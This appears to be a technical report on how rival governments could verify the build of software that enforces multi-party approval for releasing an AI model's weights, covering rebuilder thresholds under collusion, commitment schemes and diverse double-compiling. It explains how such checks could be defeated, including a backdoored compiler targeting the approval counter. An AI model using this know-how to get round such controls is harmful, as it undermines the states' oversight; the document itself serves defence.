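A state that compiles the enforcement software itself needs only one rebuilder, its own. If its hash equals the one the chips report, the match holds whatever the other eight governments say. If the hashes differ, their assurances should not settle the matter, though their results can alert the state to a mistake in its own build.

According to notes published by Reproducible Builds (2024), participants at a 2024 summit called running your own rebuilder the "trivial story" for trust, but thought it took a lot of resources, so they concentrated on helping people who don't do it. Resources are a constraint for anyone rebuilding all of Debian, but hardly for a government that has one modest program to compile. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, describe a rebuilder they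 run at a Swiss university on a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory. Building every Arch package takes at least twice that much memory, which is still within the range of an ordinary computer.

Any state that can rebuild the software itself should therefore do so. But a small country might lack the specialists to run a laboratory, or a fire or an export ban might shut a laboratory down. A government without a working laboratory has to rely on other rebuilders and decide how many of them must report a match.

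### The threshold rule

Open-source developers have not agreed on how many rebuilders are needed. According to Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, developers at the 2025 summit concluded that the number depends on the setting and that users must be able to configure it. Participants in another session suggested that "5 out of 7" might be good enough. Nobody appears to have published a threshold for rival states, but one can be worked out by simple counting.

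Let *N* be the number of rebuilders. Up to *f* of them may collude to lie, and up to *u* may fail to report because of a power cut, a missing file or a boycott. The relying state accepts a binary once *k* rebuilders report a match.

Lying rebuilders must not be able to get a tampered binary accepted on their own. They can send at most *f* false reports, so *k*, the number of matching reports needed to accept a binary, must be greater than *f*. Every accepted binary then has a matching report from at least one honest rebuilder. One is enough, because an honest rebuilder with sound tools gets the same hash only if the binary comes from the agreed source.

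A sound binary also has to get through when the liars refuse to confirm it and the absent rebuilders send nothing. Only *N* − *f* − *u* reports are certain to arrive in that case, so *k* cannot be larger than this. Together, the two conditions are:

*f* < *k* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*

A whole number *k* can satisfy both only if:

*N* ≥ 2*f* + *u* + 1

The smallest panel that can cope with one liar has three rebuilders and a threshold of two, and it works only if nobody is absent. Allowing for one absence as well requires a fourth rebuilder. Each additional liar requires two more rebuilders, one to outweigh the false report the liar might send and one to replace the honest report it might withhold.

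Suppose all nine states rebuild the software and a tenth country relies on their reports. The largest alliance among the nine has four members, so *f* is 4 and the rule requires 9 + *u* rebuilders. Nine are enough only if *u* is zero, and the threshold must then be five. If the four allies withheld their reports, all five other states would have to report a match on time.

| Liars (*f*) | Absences (*u*) | Rebuilders needed | Thresholds that work with nine |
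|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 to 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | none |

If only six of the nine had laboratories, and the four allies were among them, no threshold would work. The allies could approve a tampered binary by themselves if the threshold were four or lower, and they could block a sound one if it were higher.

These two failures are not equally bad. Blocking a sound update costs time, while accepting a tampered binary could cost the states the weights. They might reasonably choose a higher threshold than the rule allows and put up with more delays. With a threshold of seven, even six colluding states could not get a false binary accepted, but any three could hold up a sound one. That may be tolerable for a routine upgrade but not for an urgent repair. (Liars can also delay a sound binary by falsely reporting a mismatch, which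 calls for rules on what keeps running in the meantime.)

A common threshold for deployment should be at least as high as the number of approvals needed to release the weights, which is six in the nine-state example. If the states agreed to install any software that five of them had matched, five colluding states could install a version that releases the weights on a single approval. The other four would see the mismatch but could not stop the installation. With a threshold of six, the alliance of four could block every update, but it can already block every release of the weights, because the remaining five states cannot supply six approvals.

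### Why allies count as one liar

The four allies among the nine states may share an intelligence service, or the strongest member may supply the others' build machines, so a single decision could produce four false reports. That would meet a threshold of three with one to spare. A planner who treated the nine states as separate risks might miss this and assume that at most one would lie. Every threshold from two to eight would then seem to work if no state was absent, and three would look cautious.

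Adding more allies to the panel leaves the relying country less protected, even though it receives more reports. Each new ally raises *N* by one and *f* by one, but the rule requires two more rebuilders for each extra liar.

The relying country can instead count the alliance as one voice, which gives at most one match however many of its members confirm the binary. The nine states then make six voices, the alliance and the five other states. With a threshold of three voices, the system still works if the alliance recruits one more state to lie and another state is absent, since 2 × 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the country counted each state separately, the same situation would involve five liars and one absence and would require 12 rebuilders.

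This makes the rule much easier to satisfy, but the relying country has to know which states are aligned. Three states that seemed unconnected but secretly cooperated could meet a threshold of three voices, but not a threshold of five states. Alignments also change, so the relying country should review its list of blocs before each release.

According to Reproducible Builds' notes on the 2025 summit, Levsen similarly remarked that the output is probably fine if the Russians, the Chinese and the Americans agree. A match confirmed by all three is more convincing than one from a dozen friendly laboratories. But requiring all three would give each of them a veto, and two out of three would be enough if only one of them might lie.

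What counts as one rebuilder is not always obvious. In Reproducible Builds' *User verification*, participants asked whether "debian" is an identity or whether each of its build servers is one. For the nine states, the answer should depend on who controls the result. Five servers under one ministry count as one rebuilder, and so does a contractor that compiles the software for three governments.

### Tools that already count rebuilders

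Software that applies a rule of this kind already exists. On 26 November 2025, a developer known as kpcyrd released repro-threshold, which works with Debian's package installer. The user chooses which rebuilders to trust and how many of them must confirm a package (kpcyrd, 2025, *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*). When the user installs something, the program fetches the rebuilders' signed statements and allows the installation only if enough rebuilders have reproduced the binary. Debian has since added a later version to its upcoming release.

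The documentation for repro-threshold describes it as "very experimental" and states the assumption that no group of the chosen rebuilders "big enough to exceed your threshold" will collude. But a group that only equals the threshold is already big enough, so *k* must be greater than *f*.

The program has a "blindly trust" list for packages that nobody can yet reproduce, such as the Linux kernel. Users need the list because they cannot yet run a complete Debian system without such packages. The nine states should allow no exemptions, because an exempt component would be the obvious place to hide an alteration.

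The rebuilders' statements come from rebuilderd, a program that automatically recompiles the packages a Linux distribution publishes and compares the results. Since September 2025, each installation has signed its statements with a long-term key. kpcyrd's *rebuilderd v0.25.0* (2025) gives the example of a user who selects three parties, trusts them not to collude and accepts a package if two of them confirm it. This rule still works if one party lies or one is absent, but not if both happen at once.

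The participants at the 2024 summit wanted to separate reporting results from deciding what to do with them. Rebuilders would add signed results to a shared log that nobody can edit afterwards, and each user would apply their own threshold. This would suit rival states, because they could share a log without agreeing on whom to trust. A signed entry would also make it hard for a government to deny later that it had reported a match.

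Somebody still has to check that old entries do not disappear from the log. The participants called this party a witness and noted that running one costs far less than running a rebuilder. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* gives a working example in which two of three witnesses must vouch for a log. A country with no build laboratory could still act as a witness.

*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that collects signed build results from independent users of NixOS, a version of Linux. A trial installation gathered more than 150,000 reports. All of them go through one central server, which Malka and Engelen acknowledge as a limitation. The operator of such a server could not forge a report without the builder's key, but could withhold a report of a mismatch. Each of the nine states should therefore keep its own copy of the log and send its reports directly to all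 the others.

### How few rebuilders exist

The software is available, but few people run it. In May 2026, Levsen counted about five rebuilderd installations for Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. He runs the best-known Debian installation, and asked his audience "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" when he appealed for more installations.

Published lists overstate how many rebuilders are available to users. Debian Wiki's list of known rebuilderd instances has six numbered rows, but only four give a public address. ArchWiki's *rebuilderd* page lists five for Arch and marks one link as dead. Of the other four, Arch's own developers run one, and university laboratories in New York and Lucerne run two. An Arch user who wanted to allow for one rebuilder giving false results and another being unavailable would need all four.

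An additional rebuilder can be useful even when nobody is cheating. The one in Lucerne helped Drexel and colleagues find that 16 packages related to Certbot, which obtains security certificates for websites, did not match their official versions. The cause was a previously unnoticed flaw in how Arch's packagers updated version numbers.

In *Workshop to setup rebuilderd and rebuilderd-worker on your hardware*, Levsen (2025) asked participants in a session on setting up a Debian rebuilder to bring one or two modern machines with at least 300 GB of disk space, so the cost of equipment does not explain the shortage. A more likely reason is that everybody benefits from a rebuilder, whoever pays for it, and someone at the 2025 summit raised this free-rider problem. Governments have a stronger reason to take part, but some might still be tempted to leave the work to others.

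### Rebuilders that copy the answer

A laboratory can report a match without compiling anything. The chips report the hash of the deployed binary, so an understaffed laboratory can copy that hash, sign it and submit it. Its reports will be correct until somebody tampers with the binary, when it will confirm the tampered version. A copier therefore belongs in *f*, not *u*, even if it means no harm. Copiers need not be allies, so the relying country cannot work out how many there are from knowing the alliances.

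A signature does not prove that a rebuilder did the work, because anyone can lie in a signed statement, as participants at the 2025 summit observed. Their list of requirements for a rebuilder network includes a way to verify the work was done, but only as an optional item. It should be compulsory for the nine states. No source describes how states could enforce it, so the procedures below are inferences.

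One approach is to hide the answer until everybody has finished. Tor Browser, which protects its users' anonymity, offers a precedent: its builders start without a known hash and compare their results afterwards. The nine states could make this stricter with sealed commitments:

1. The states circulate the source and the build record, but no binary and no hash.
2. State *i* compiles the source and computes its hash, *h*ᵢ = *h*(*C*ᵢ(*S*)). It also picks a long random number, *r*ᵢ.
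3. By an agreed deadline, it signs and publishes the commitment *c*ᵢ = *h*(*i*, *v*, *h*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ), where *v* is the version of the software.
4. Once all the commitments are in the log, every state discloses its *h*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ.
5. Everyone recomputes the commitments. If a state's disclosed values do not give its commitment, it has changed its answer, and its report does not count.
6. If enough of the hashes agree, the states load a binary with that hash and check that the chips report the same value.

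The random number prevents a state that has guessed the hash from testing its guess against another state's commitment. Because each commitment includes the state's own name, *i*, a state cannot republish another's commitment and later repeat the values that the other state discloses. The procedure also needs no official supplier, since any state whose hash matches the others' can provide the binary.

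But a friendly government could pass on its hash before the deadline. To make this harder, the states could require each sealed commitment to also include the hashes of all the intermediate files. A compiler normally turns each source file into a separate object file, and a linker then joins these files into the finished binary. The hashes of the object files cannot be worked out from the final hash, so a laboratory that had obtained only the final hash could not complete its commitment.

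Participants at the 2024 summit pointed out that intermediate results sometimes differ even when the final binaries match. The build record would therefore have to specify which intermediate files should be identical. An ally could still hand over the complete list, but that would require deliberate collusion, not just a leaked number.

Neither measure helps when the hash is already known, for example because one state has compiled an urgent repair and announced the result, or because the states are reviewing an archived version. In these cases, the states could have an inspection team announce the hash of a binary that was not built from the published source. Honest rebuilders would report a mismatch, so a reported match would expose a copier.

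The inspectors would first have to put a sealed statement in the log saying that the release was a test, and open it afterwards. Otherwise a state caught tampering with a binary could claim that it had only been testing the others. The planted binary should never reach the data centre.

If a tenth of all releases are tests planted by the inspectors, a laboratory that always copies has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of escaping detection in 20 checks. Getting this below 5% takes 29 checks, or more than seven years at four releases a year. A laboratory that copies only half the time has about a 36% chance of escaping detection in 20 checks. The inspectors should therefore make tests a much larger share of releases. If half of all releases were tests, a laboratory that always copies would have only a 3% chance of escaping detection in five checks.

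Planted binaries cannot expose a state that rebuilds the software but intends to lie, because it would report every test correctly and lie only about the release that mattered. The threshold has to protect against that state. The checks on copying only keep careless laboratories from adding to the number of false reports.

A cryptographic proof might eventually make some of these checks unnecessary. In a paper that Reproducible Builds summarised in February, Ron and Monperrus ran a compiler inside a system that produces a proof along with the binary. The proof shows that a particular compiler processed a particular source. A country without a laboratory could check the proof instead of counting reports, but it would still have to trust the compiler.

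### Why more rebuilders stop helping

According to rebuilderd's documentation, the more people run rebuilders, the harder it is to compromise all of them. In *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues similarly think an attacker is unlikely to compromise the build processes of Google, Microsoft and Amazon at the same time. Both arguments depend on the rebuilders failing independently.

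Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any given rebuilder, meaning that the attacker can make it confirm a tampered binary. If the risks are independent, the chance of compromising all four rebuilders on a panel is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each rebuilder's risk comes from something all of them share, such as a common tool. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and each rebuilder has a separate risk of about 0.045. The chance that all *N* fail is then approximately:

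0.005 + 0.045ᴺ

| Rebuilders | All fail, independent risks | All fail, a tenth of the risk shared |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.0050 |
| 9 | 0.000000000002 | 0.0050 |

With four rebuilders, the shared risk makes total failure about 800 times as likely as it would be if the risks were independent. Going from four rebuilders to nine barely lowers the chance of total failure when the risk is shared. The shared risk also weakens the threshold of five out of nine. An attacker has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of compromising at least five rebuilders if the risks are independent, but about a 1 in 200 chance with the shared risk.

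Nobody has measured these probabilities for real rebuilders, so the figures only illustrate the pattern. Reducing the shared part, by using different tools and machines, can achieve more than adding laboratories. If the shared part fell from a tenth to a fiftieth, the chance that both rebuilders on a panel of two would fail would be about 0.0034, which is lower than the figure for the panel of nine in the table.

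Rebuilders can all miss the same attack. In 2024, someone hid malicious code in xz, a widely used compression tool. As Benedetti and colleagues explain, the file that activated the code was missing from the public source repository, but the archive released to users contained build instructions generated from it. Debian's reproducible-builds project used that archive as its source and did not detect the attack. Extra rebuilders using the same archive would also have missed it, however many there were.

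Anyone who finds a flaw in software that all the laboratories run could also attack every laboratory connected to the internet, which is a strong reason to build offline.

Disconnecting the machines does not help if they all have the same corrupted compiler already. All nine states would then honestly report a match, and no threshold would protect them.

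## Detecting a corrupted compiler by diverse double-compiling

The nine states cannot avoid a shared corrupted compiler simply by each building the enforcement software with a different compiler. Unrelated compilers turn the same source code into different instructions, so the hashes would not match even if every state was honest.

The states could read the shared compiler's source code and find nothing wrong, even if the compiler itself was corrupted. If they used that compiler to recompile the clean source, they could get another corrupted copy.

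### How a compiler passes on hidden code

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the problem to Paul Karger and Roger Schell's security review of Multics, an early operating system. In 1974 they pointed out that an intruder could hide code in the Multics compiler for the language PL/I. That compiler was itself written in PL/I, so the hidden code could copy itself into every new version.

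Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the attack famous in a lecture. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with a harmless example of how a compiler can contain something that its source does not. In the C language, \v stands for a character called a vertical tab, which has the numeric code 11. To add \v to a C compiler, a programmer first has to put the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once that source is compiled, the new binary can translate \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number then appears nowhere in that part of the source, but each compiler binary still puts it into the next one it compiles.

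In the trusting-trust attack, Thompson used the same trick to hide malicious code. He added two pieces of code to the C compiler's source. One detected when the compiler was compiling Unix's login program and made that program accept a password Thompson knew. The other detected when the compiler was compiling a new copy of itself and inserted both pieces into the copy. After compiling this source once and installing the binary, an attacker can restore the clean source. Any compiler built from the clean source with that binary will still contain both pieces, and so will the compilers built with it.

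Someone who wanted to steal the AI model's weights would make the compiler add a backdoor to the approval counter instead of the login program. Experts from all nine states could read the source of both the counter and the compiler without finding the backdoor.

Thompson tried his corrupted compiler on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. He also altered the tool that turns binaries back into readable instructions, to hide the added code. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group noticed this and experimented until the added code stopped copying itself, though Thompson was not sure they ever realised what they had found. Future attackers may not make this mistake, and a corrected version of Thompson's code has been public since 2023.

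Wheeler thinks a government might find the attack worthwhile, because it could assign hundreds of experts to the work for decades. The best-known attacks on development tools have been cruder. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools, and one security company estimated that this put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps.

Ordinary precautions do not stop a trusting-trust attack. Many compilers have a self-test in which the compiler compiles its own source code, the resulting binary compiles the same source again, and the developers check that the two outputs are identical. A corrupted compiler can pass this test because each generation copies the hidden code into the next. If all nine states switched to another compiler, they would all depend on that one instead. They could compile the enforcement software with two unrelated compilers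 and compare the results, but no general procedure can determine whether two different binaries behave the same way.

### Two compilations and a comparison

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) reduces detecting a corrupted compiler to checking whether two files are identical. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it, worked out its assumptions and gave the first public demonstration.

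The suspect compiler is *A*, and its published source is *s*ₐ. The tester also needs a second, unrelated compiler, *T*. Let *c*(*s*, *e*) be the binary that compiler *e* produces from source *s*. Suppose for now that *A* compiled itself, so that *A* = *c*(*s*ₐ, *A*).

The tester should first confirm this by having *A* compile *s*ₐ. If the result is not *A*, the tester has the wrong source, settings or tools, and the rest of the test will fail too. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, so the tester then carries out two more compilations:

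stage 1 = *c*(*s*ₐ, *T*)

stage 2 = *c*(*s*ₐ, stage 1)

Finally, the tester compares stage 2 with *A*, bit for bit. If *A* is honest, the two should be identical.

This holds even though *T* and *A* are different compilers and stage 1 will almost certainly differ from *A*. Wheeler explains why with the example of a program that adds 2 and 2 and prints the result. Two C compilers will turn this program into different binaries, but both will print 4, because the source determines what the program does and the compiler only chooses the instructions for doing it.

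A compiler is also a program, but its output is a binary instead of a number. Stage 1 and an honest *A* are two translations of the same source, *s*ₐ. They contain different instructions but do the same job, so they produce the same output when they are given the same input. If that input is *s*ₐ itself, then:

*c*(*s*ₐ, stage 1) = *c*(*s*ₐ, *A*)

The left side is stage 2. The right side is *A*, because *A* compiled itself. Stage 2 is therefore identical to *A*, whichever compiler the tester chose as *T*.

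Now suppose that *A* is corrupted. It still reproduces itself when it compiles *s*ₐ, because its hidden code inserts a copy of itself into the output. But *T* has no such code, so stage 1 is a faithful translation of the clean source and doesn't contain it either. Stage 2 is therefore also clean, and the comparison shows that it differs from *A*, which contains the extra code.

### When another compiler built the suspect one

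Developers often build a compiler with a different one, perhaps just its previous version. Call this parent compiler *P* and its source *s*ₚ, so that *A* = *c*(*s*ₐ, *P*). The tester then uses *T* to compile the parent's source first:

stage 1 = *c*(*s*ₚ, *T*)

stage 2 = *c*(*s*ₐ, stage 1)

Stage 1 now does the same job as an uncorrupted *P*, so it should compile *s*ₐ into the same binary that *P* produced. The version for a self-built compiler is the special case in which *s*ₚ and *s*ₐ are the same.

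When the two sources differ, the states have to read both. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which somebody adds malicious code to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from the source of version 3. The version 2 binary then inserts the malicious code into the version 3 binary, even though the version 3 source is clean. If a tester used the version 2 source as *s*ₚ, stage 1 would contain the malicious code. Stage 2 would then be identical to the corrupted version 3, and the test would not detect the corruption.

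The nine states could avoid this by checking every change between versions. Agreeing on a compiler that has compiled itself would be simpler, because they would then have only one source to read.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler proved formally that DDC works, using one program to find the proofs and another to check every step. His main theorem is that if stage 2 is identical to *A*, then *A* does exactly what its source specifies and nothing else. The argument is short:

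1. *T* translates *s*ₚ accurately, so stage 1 does what *s*ₚ specifies.
2. *s*ₚ specifies a compiler that translates *s*ₐ accurately, so stage 2 does what *s*ₐ specifies.
3. *A* is identical to stage 2, so *A* also does what *s*ₐ specifies.

The theorem holds if *T* and *s*ₚ are good enough for these two compilations and the tester carried them out as described, regardless of who built *A* or how. The nine states could therefore apply it to a compiler from a supplier that none of them trusts.

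A second theorem shows that an honest compiler will pass the test, but it needs more assumptions. *A* must have been built from *s*ₐ with *P* in the way the record describes. The parent compiler *P* must do what its own source specifies and must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. Its source must not rely on features that different compilers or machines handle differently.

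A pass is therefore much more informative than a failure. If stage 2 is identical to *A* and the main theorem's assumptions hold, nothing is hidden in *A*. If stage 2 and *A* differ, at least one assumption is false, but the test does not show which. Somebody may have corrupted *A*, or the tester may have used the wrong setting.

*T* only has to compile *s*ₚ correctly, including any non-standard language features that *s*ₚ uses, and contain no hidden code that would affect the result of the test. It can be slow, produce slow programs and have bugs that do not affect this job. It does not have to be deterministic or able to compile anything except *s*ₚ. It could even contain malicious code aimed at other programs.

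A state could therefore write its own small compiler to use as *T*. Keeping that compiler secret until the test would make it very hard for an attacker to corrupt in advance.

A corrupted operating system could also defeat the test by showing the tester a clean copy of *A* while running a corrupted one. To prevent this, Wheeler suggests shutting down the suspect system and reading the file directly from its disk. He also recommends running the test on isolated machines that do nothing else.

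In *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, Silva and Pereira (2025) object that DDC still depends on at least one trustworthy compiler. If an attacker has compromised both *A* and *T*, the hidden code may survive. They propose using simple rules to compute one number from the source and another from the binary, then checking that the two are equal. So far, their system handles only a subset of C without features such as pointer arithmetic. The nine states could consider it for a very small program, but could not yet use it to check a standard C compiler.

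### Tests on real compilers

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler. As *T* he used GCC, a much larger free compiler that comes with every major version of Linux. He had built the copy of tcc himself and had good reason to think it was clean, but stage 2 did not match it.

He eventually found two causes. The source code of tcc relied on a rule for converting numbers that tcc applied incorrectly. GCC applied the rule correctly, so the version of tcc compiled by GCC wrote some instructions in three bytes, while the version compiled by tcc used six bytes for instructions with the same effect. tcc also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes, which kept whatever data was already there.

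Wheeler changed the source slightly to avoid both problems, and stage 2 was then identical to tcc. DDC's alarm over the number rule was correct, because an ordinary bug had made the tcc binary behave slightly differently from what its source specified.

The next test used a malicious compiler. Another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had written two small compilers for a version of the Lisp language, one correct and one with a trusting-trust attack. Both compiled an ordinary test program correctly, and both reproduced themselves from the clean source. Their results differed only when they compiled a particular login program.

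Wheeler used an existing Lisp system as *T*. Stage 2 was identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one. When he listed the differences, he could see at once that the corrupted compiler was looking for the login program. A large compiler would be harder to analyse, especially if the attacker had disguised the added code.

Wheeler's largest test was on GCC's C compiler. He used Intel's commercial compiler as *T* because it came from a separate organisation and was unlikely to share much code with GCC. GCC's licence restricts how others may reuse its code, so Intel would have risked a serious copyright case by copying from it.

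Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the copy of GCC distributed with Fedora, a version of Linux. They failed because Fedora's developers had not recorded enough about how they built that copy, and an engineer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, could not supply the missing details. Wheeler built his own copy instead. He chose an old version, 3.0.4, because Intel's compiler could not easily compile three newer ones.

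He then had to solve three problems:

- The finished compiler contained the full name of the folder in which he had built it, so both builds had to use the same folder.
- The build instructions used an outdated form of a common command, which newer systems interpreted differently.
- GCC's instructions were supposed to recompile everything at each step, but they reused one library from the step before. The finished binary therefore mixed the output of two compilers.

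The library problem took a long time to find. Once Wheeler corrected the build instructions, stage 2 was identical to his copy of GCC.

This shows that DDC can work on a large, widely used compiler. The test did not cover the separate programs that GCC needs, such as the assembler and linker, and it does not show that the copies of GCC other people download are clean. The nine states should expect their first attempt to fail for reasons other than tampering, as it did with tcc and GCC, and should allow time to find the causes before they need the compiler.

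### Later uses and the Go toolchain

Few people have applied DDC since. On his website, Wheeler describes one practical use, by the developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. They compiled Mes on three versions of Linux, each with a different major version of GCC, and later with tcc. The results were identical every time. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three systems had so much in common.

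Students have also staged attacks to detect them. In 2018, Yrjan Skrimstad at the University of Oslo put a trusting-trust attack into a compiler for the Go programming language and exposed it by running DDC with three compilers. In a 2023 master's thesis, Niklas Rosencrantz did something similar for a hypothetical theft of Bitcoin. These projects show that other people can repeat the method, but in each case the tester already knew there was an attack to find.

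The Go language's official toolchain comes close to using DDC routinely. *Go under the hood* (golang.design) explains that developers build each new version of Go with an older one. *cmd/dist* (rsc, 2023) reports changes after which anyone who builds Go 1.21 from the same source should get the same binaries, whichever version from 1.17 onward they start with and whatever computer they use. This is the same property that makes stage 2 independent of *T*.

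*Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) presents reproducible builds as a defence against attackers who replace the published binaries but leave the source unchanged. The Go project (2026) reports that anyone can now reproduce its official downloads and that it rebuilds them itself every day.

These rebuilds would not necessarily detect a trusting-trust attack. If somebody had hidden self-copying code in an early version of Go, every later version could have inherited it, and starting from version 1.17 or 1.20 would give the same corrupted result. A proper DDC test would have to start from a Go compiler that does not descend from the official one. Since the official build is already reproducible, most of the preparation is done.

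### Could two compilers make the same mistake?

A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson seems to undermine DDC. They tested N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs to the same specification and a computer accepts the answer that most of the programs give. The method assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran such programs on a million test inputs and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, perhaps because some parts of a task are hard for everyone. *T* and *A* might also go wrong in the same way, and DDC would then report that a faulty compiler was sound.

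Wheeler replies that DDC is designed to detect trusting-trust attacks, which are quite different from shared mistakes. Such an attack requires clever code that detects particular programs, alters them and copies itself. Two teams might both misread a difficult part of a specification, but they are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident. In addition, Knight and Leveson's programs had to agree on a huge range of inputs, while DDC depends only on how the compilers handle two pieces of source code, *s*ₚ and *s*ₐ.

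He concedes that the experiment does apply if both compilers happen to miscompile this source in the same way. He thinks this is rare because developers test mature compilers heavily, often by having them compile themselves. It also matters less because DDC is meant to expose hidden attacks, not to prove that a compiler has no bugs.

This answer is convincing for accidents. Knight and Leveson's result is a bigger problem for Cankaya's proposal to compare separately sourced systems, because independently written approval counters might all mishandle the same unusual case.

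But an attacker would try to make *A* and *T* fail together on purpose. This would require hidden code in both compilers that has exactly the same effect on stage 2 as on *A*, since the comparison would reveal any difference. Wheeler thinks the defender has the advantage, because the attacker doesn't know which compiler the tester will use and so must corrupt every one the tester might choose.

That advantage is smaller if the tester picks from a short list. An intelligence service with years to prepare might corrupt several popular C compilers, but would find it much harder to corrupt one that a rival government had written in secret.

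### Nine states and nine second compilers

No source describes how rival governments would use DDC together, so what follows is an inference from Wheeler's method. The states would first agree on the source and build record of one self-built compiler, *A*. Each state *i* would then choose its own second compiler, *T*ᵢ, and calculate:

*D*ᵢ = *c*(*s*ₐ, *c*(*s*ₐ, *T*ᵢ))

Here *D*ᵢ is the stage 2 binary that state *i* obtains. Because stage 2 does not depend on the choice of *T*, nine sound tests should give nine identical binaries even though the states started with nine different compilers. The states can use different compilers to check *A* and still get the same hash for the enforcement software, because they all compile that software with *A*.

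The nine results could form several patterns:

| Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| All nine equal *A* | *A* does what its source specifies, or all nine second compilers carry the same corruption |
| All nine equal one another but not *A* | *A* is corrupted, *A* contains the effects of an ordinary bug, or the build record is wrong |
| Eight equal *A* and one differs | The ninth state's compiler or build is faulty, or *A* and the other eight compilers share a corruption |

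Suppose that *A* is corrupted and eight of the second compilers carry the same hidden code. Eight states will report no problem. The ninth, whose compiler is clean, will get a binary that differs from *A*. This follows from Wheeler's main theorem, because if the ninth state's binary were identical to *A*, *A* would do only what its source specifies, so it would not be corrupted.

One clean second compiler is therefore enough to expose the corruption. The states should not decide by majority vote whether a compiler is corrupted, because the one state that disagrees may be the only one with a sound test. They can be cautious because they can keep using the same compiler for years and will rarely need to approve a new one quickly.

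A state could also invent a difference to cause delay. The other eight should ask it for its stage 2 binary, its second compiler and the exact commands it used. If they repeat the two compilations and get the same binary, the reported difference is real. This does not prove that *A* is at fault, because the reporting state could have supplied a corrupted compiler. The others can write or obtain further compilers and run the test again. If several unrelated compilers give the same stage 2 and only *A* differs, the problem is probably in *A* or its build record.

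Even then, the states would not know who had corrupted the compiler. The state that proposed *A* would be an obvious suspect, but it might have downloaded the compiler in good faith. Self-copying code can survive through many versions of a compiler, so an outsider might have inserted it long before the nine states began negotiating. Wheeler notes that the longer such an attack goes undetected, the harder it is to identify the attacker.

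The states could also do without the original *A*. If all nine obtained the same stage 2 binary, they could put its hash in the build record and use that binary as their common compiler. No state or company would have supplied the binary, and it could contain hidden code only if that code was in the source or if all nine tests had introduced the same code.

The states would have to check more than the compiler. Thompson pointed out that he could have hidden his code in any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler. Wheeler's answer is to treat all such tools as part of *A*, which can include the linker, the libraries and even the operating system. The test then requires the source code for all of them and takes more work, which is another reason for the states to choose a small toolchain and change it rarely.

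They should also choose a programming language that already has several compilers and, before agreeing on *A*, check that other compilers can compile its source. Wheeler's difficulties with newer versions of GCC show that they cannot assume this.

The nine compilers may be related even if each state chooses its own *T*. If every state picked a different release of GCC, hidden code from an early release could be present in all nine, and *A* would pass every test.

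## How different the tools and machines must be

The nine states could test their common compiler with nine unrelated second compilers and still run every test under Linux, on Intel processors, with the same linker. A fault in Linux, the processors or the linker could then affect every result. Because even a small shared risk quickly cancels the benefit of extra rebuilders, the states need to know what their tools have in common.

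The build record fixes the tools, the operating system and the type of processor, but a state can still vary what the listed tools run on, such as the machine, and how it obtains them. For example, it could build the common compiler from source by its own route. As with diverse double-compiling (DDC), the finished tool should be identical whatever the route.

### Compilers, linkers and other utilities

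For DDC, each state needs a second compiler that is unrelated to the common one. Clang and GCC, for example, come from separate projects. Both are free, so a state mainly needs specialists' time to make the second compiler accept the common compiler's source code.

The states would have more compilers to choose from when building the common compiler if its source were plain C, as it is for tcc and older versions of GCC. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, from the Guix Linux distribution, notes that GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0 in 2013. This rules out the many small compilers that handle only C.

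Besides the compiler, the linker and other utilities may also modify, copy or package the program. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that tools other than compilers can carry a trusting-trust attack through a whole distribution. Changing only the compiler would not expose such an attack, because the same corrupted tool would handle both binaries that the tester compares.

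The states should therefore follow Wheeler's advice to test all these tools together with the compiler, which means each state needs a second set of them. The project that develops Clang also has its own assembler, linker and file utilities, so a complete second set takes little more work to obtain than the compiler alone. The states can leave out any utility that the enforcement software does not need.

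### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Every toolchain starts from a bootstrap seed, a set of binaries that somebody else made. If all nine states start from the same seed, code hidden in it could reach every tool they build, including their second compilers. Guix's seed used to be about 250 MB, too much to check by hand. Its developers have since reduced the starting point for compilers to a program of 357 bytes.

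This program, called hex0, reads a text file of paired hexadecimal digits, ignores comments and writes one byte for each pair. The pair 58, for example, becomes a byte that an x86 processor reads as a single instruction. Guix counts the seed as source code because the binary and the text correspond byte for byte. A specialist can check all 357 bytes against the processor's manual, and a state could type them in itself.

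The rest of the toolchain grows from this seed:

1. A project called stage0 uses hex0 to build slightly more capable translators, which let programmers write names instead of numerical addresses.
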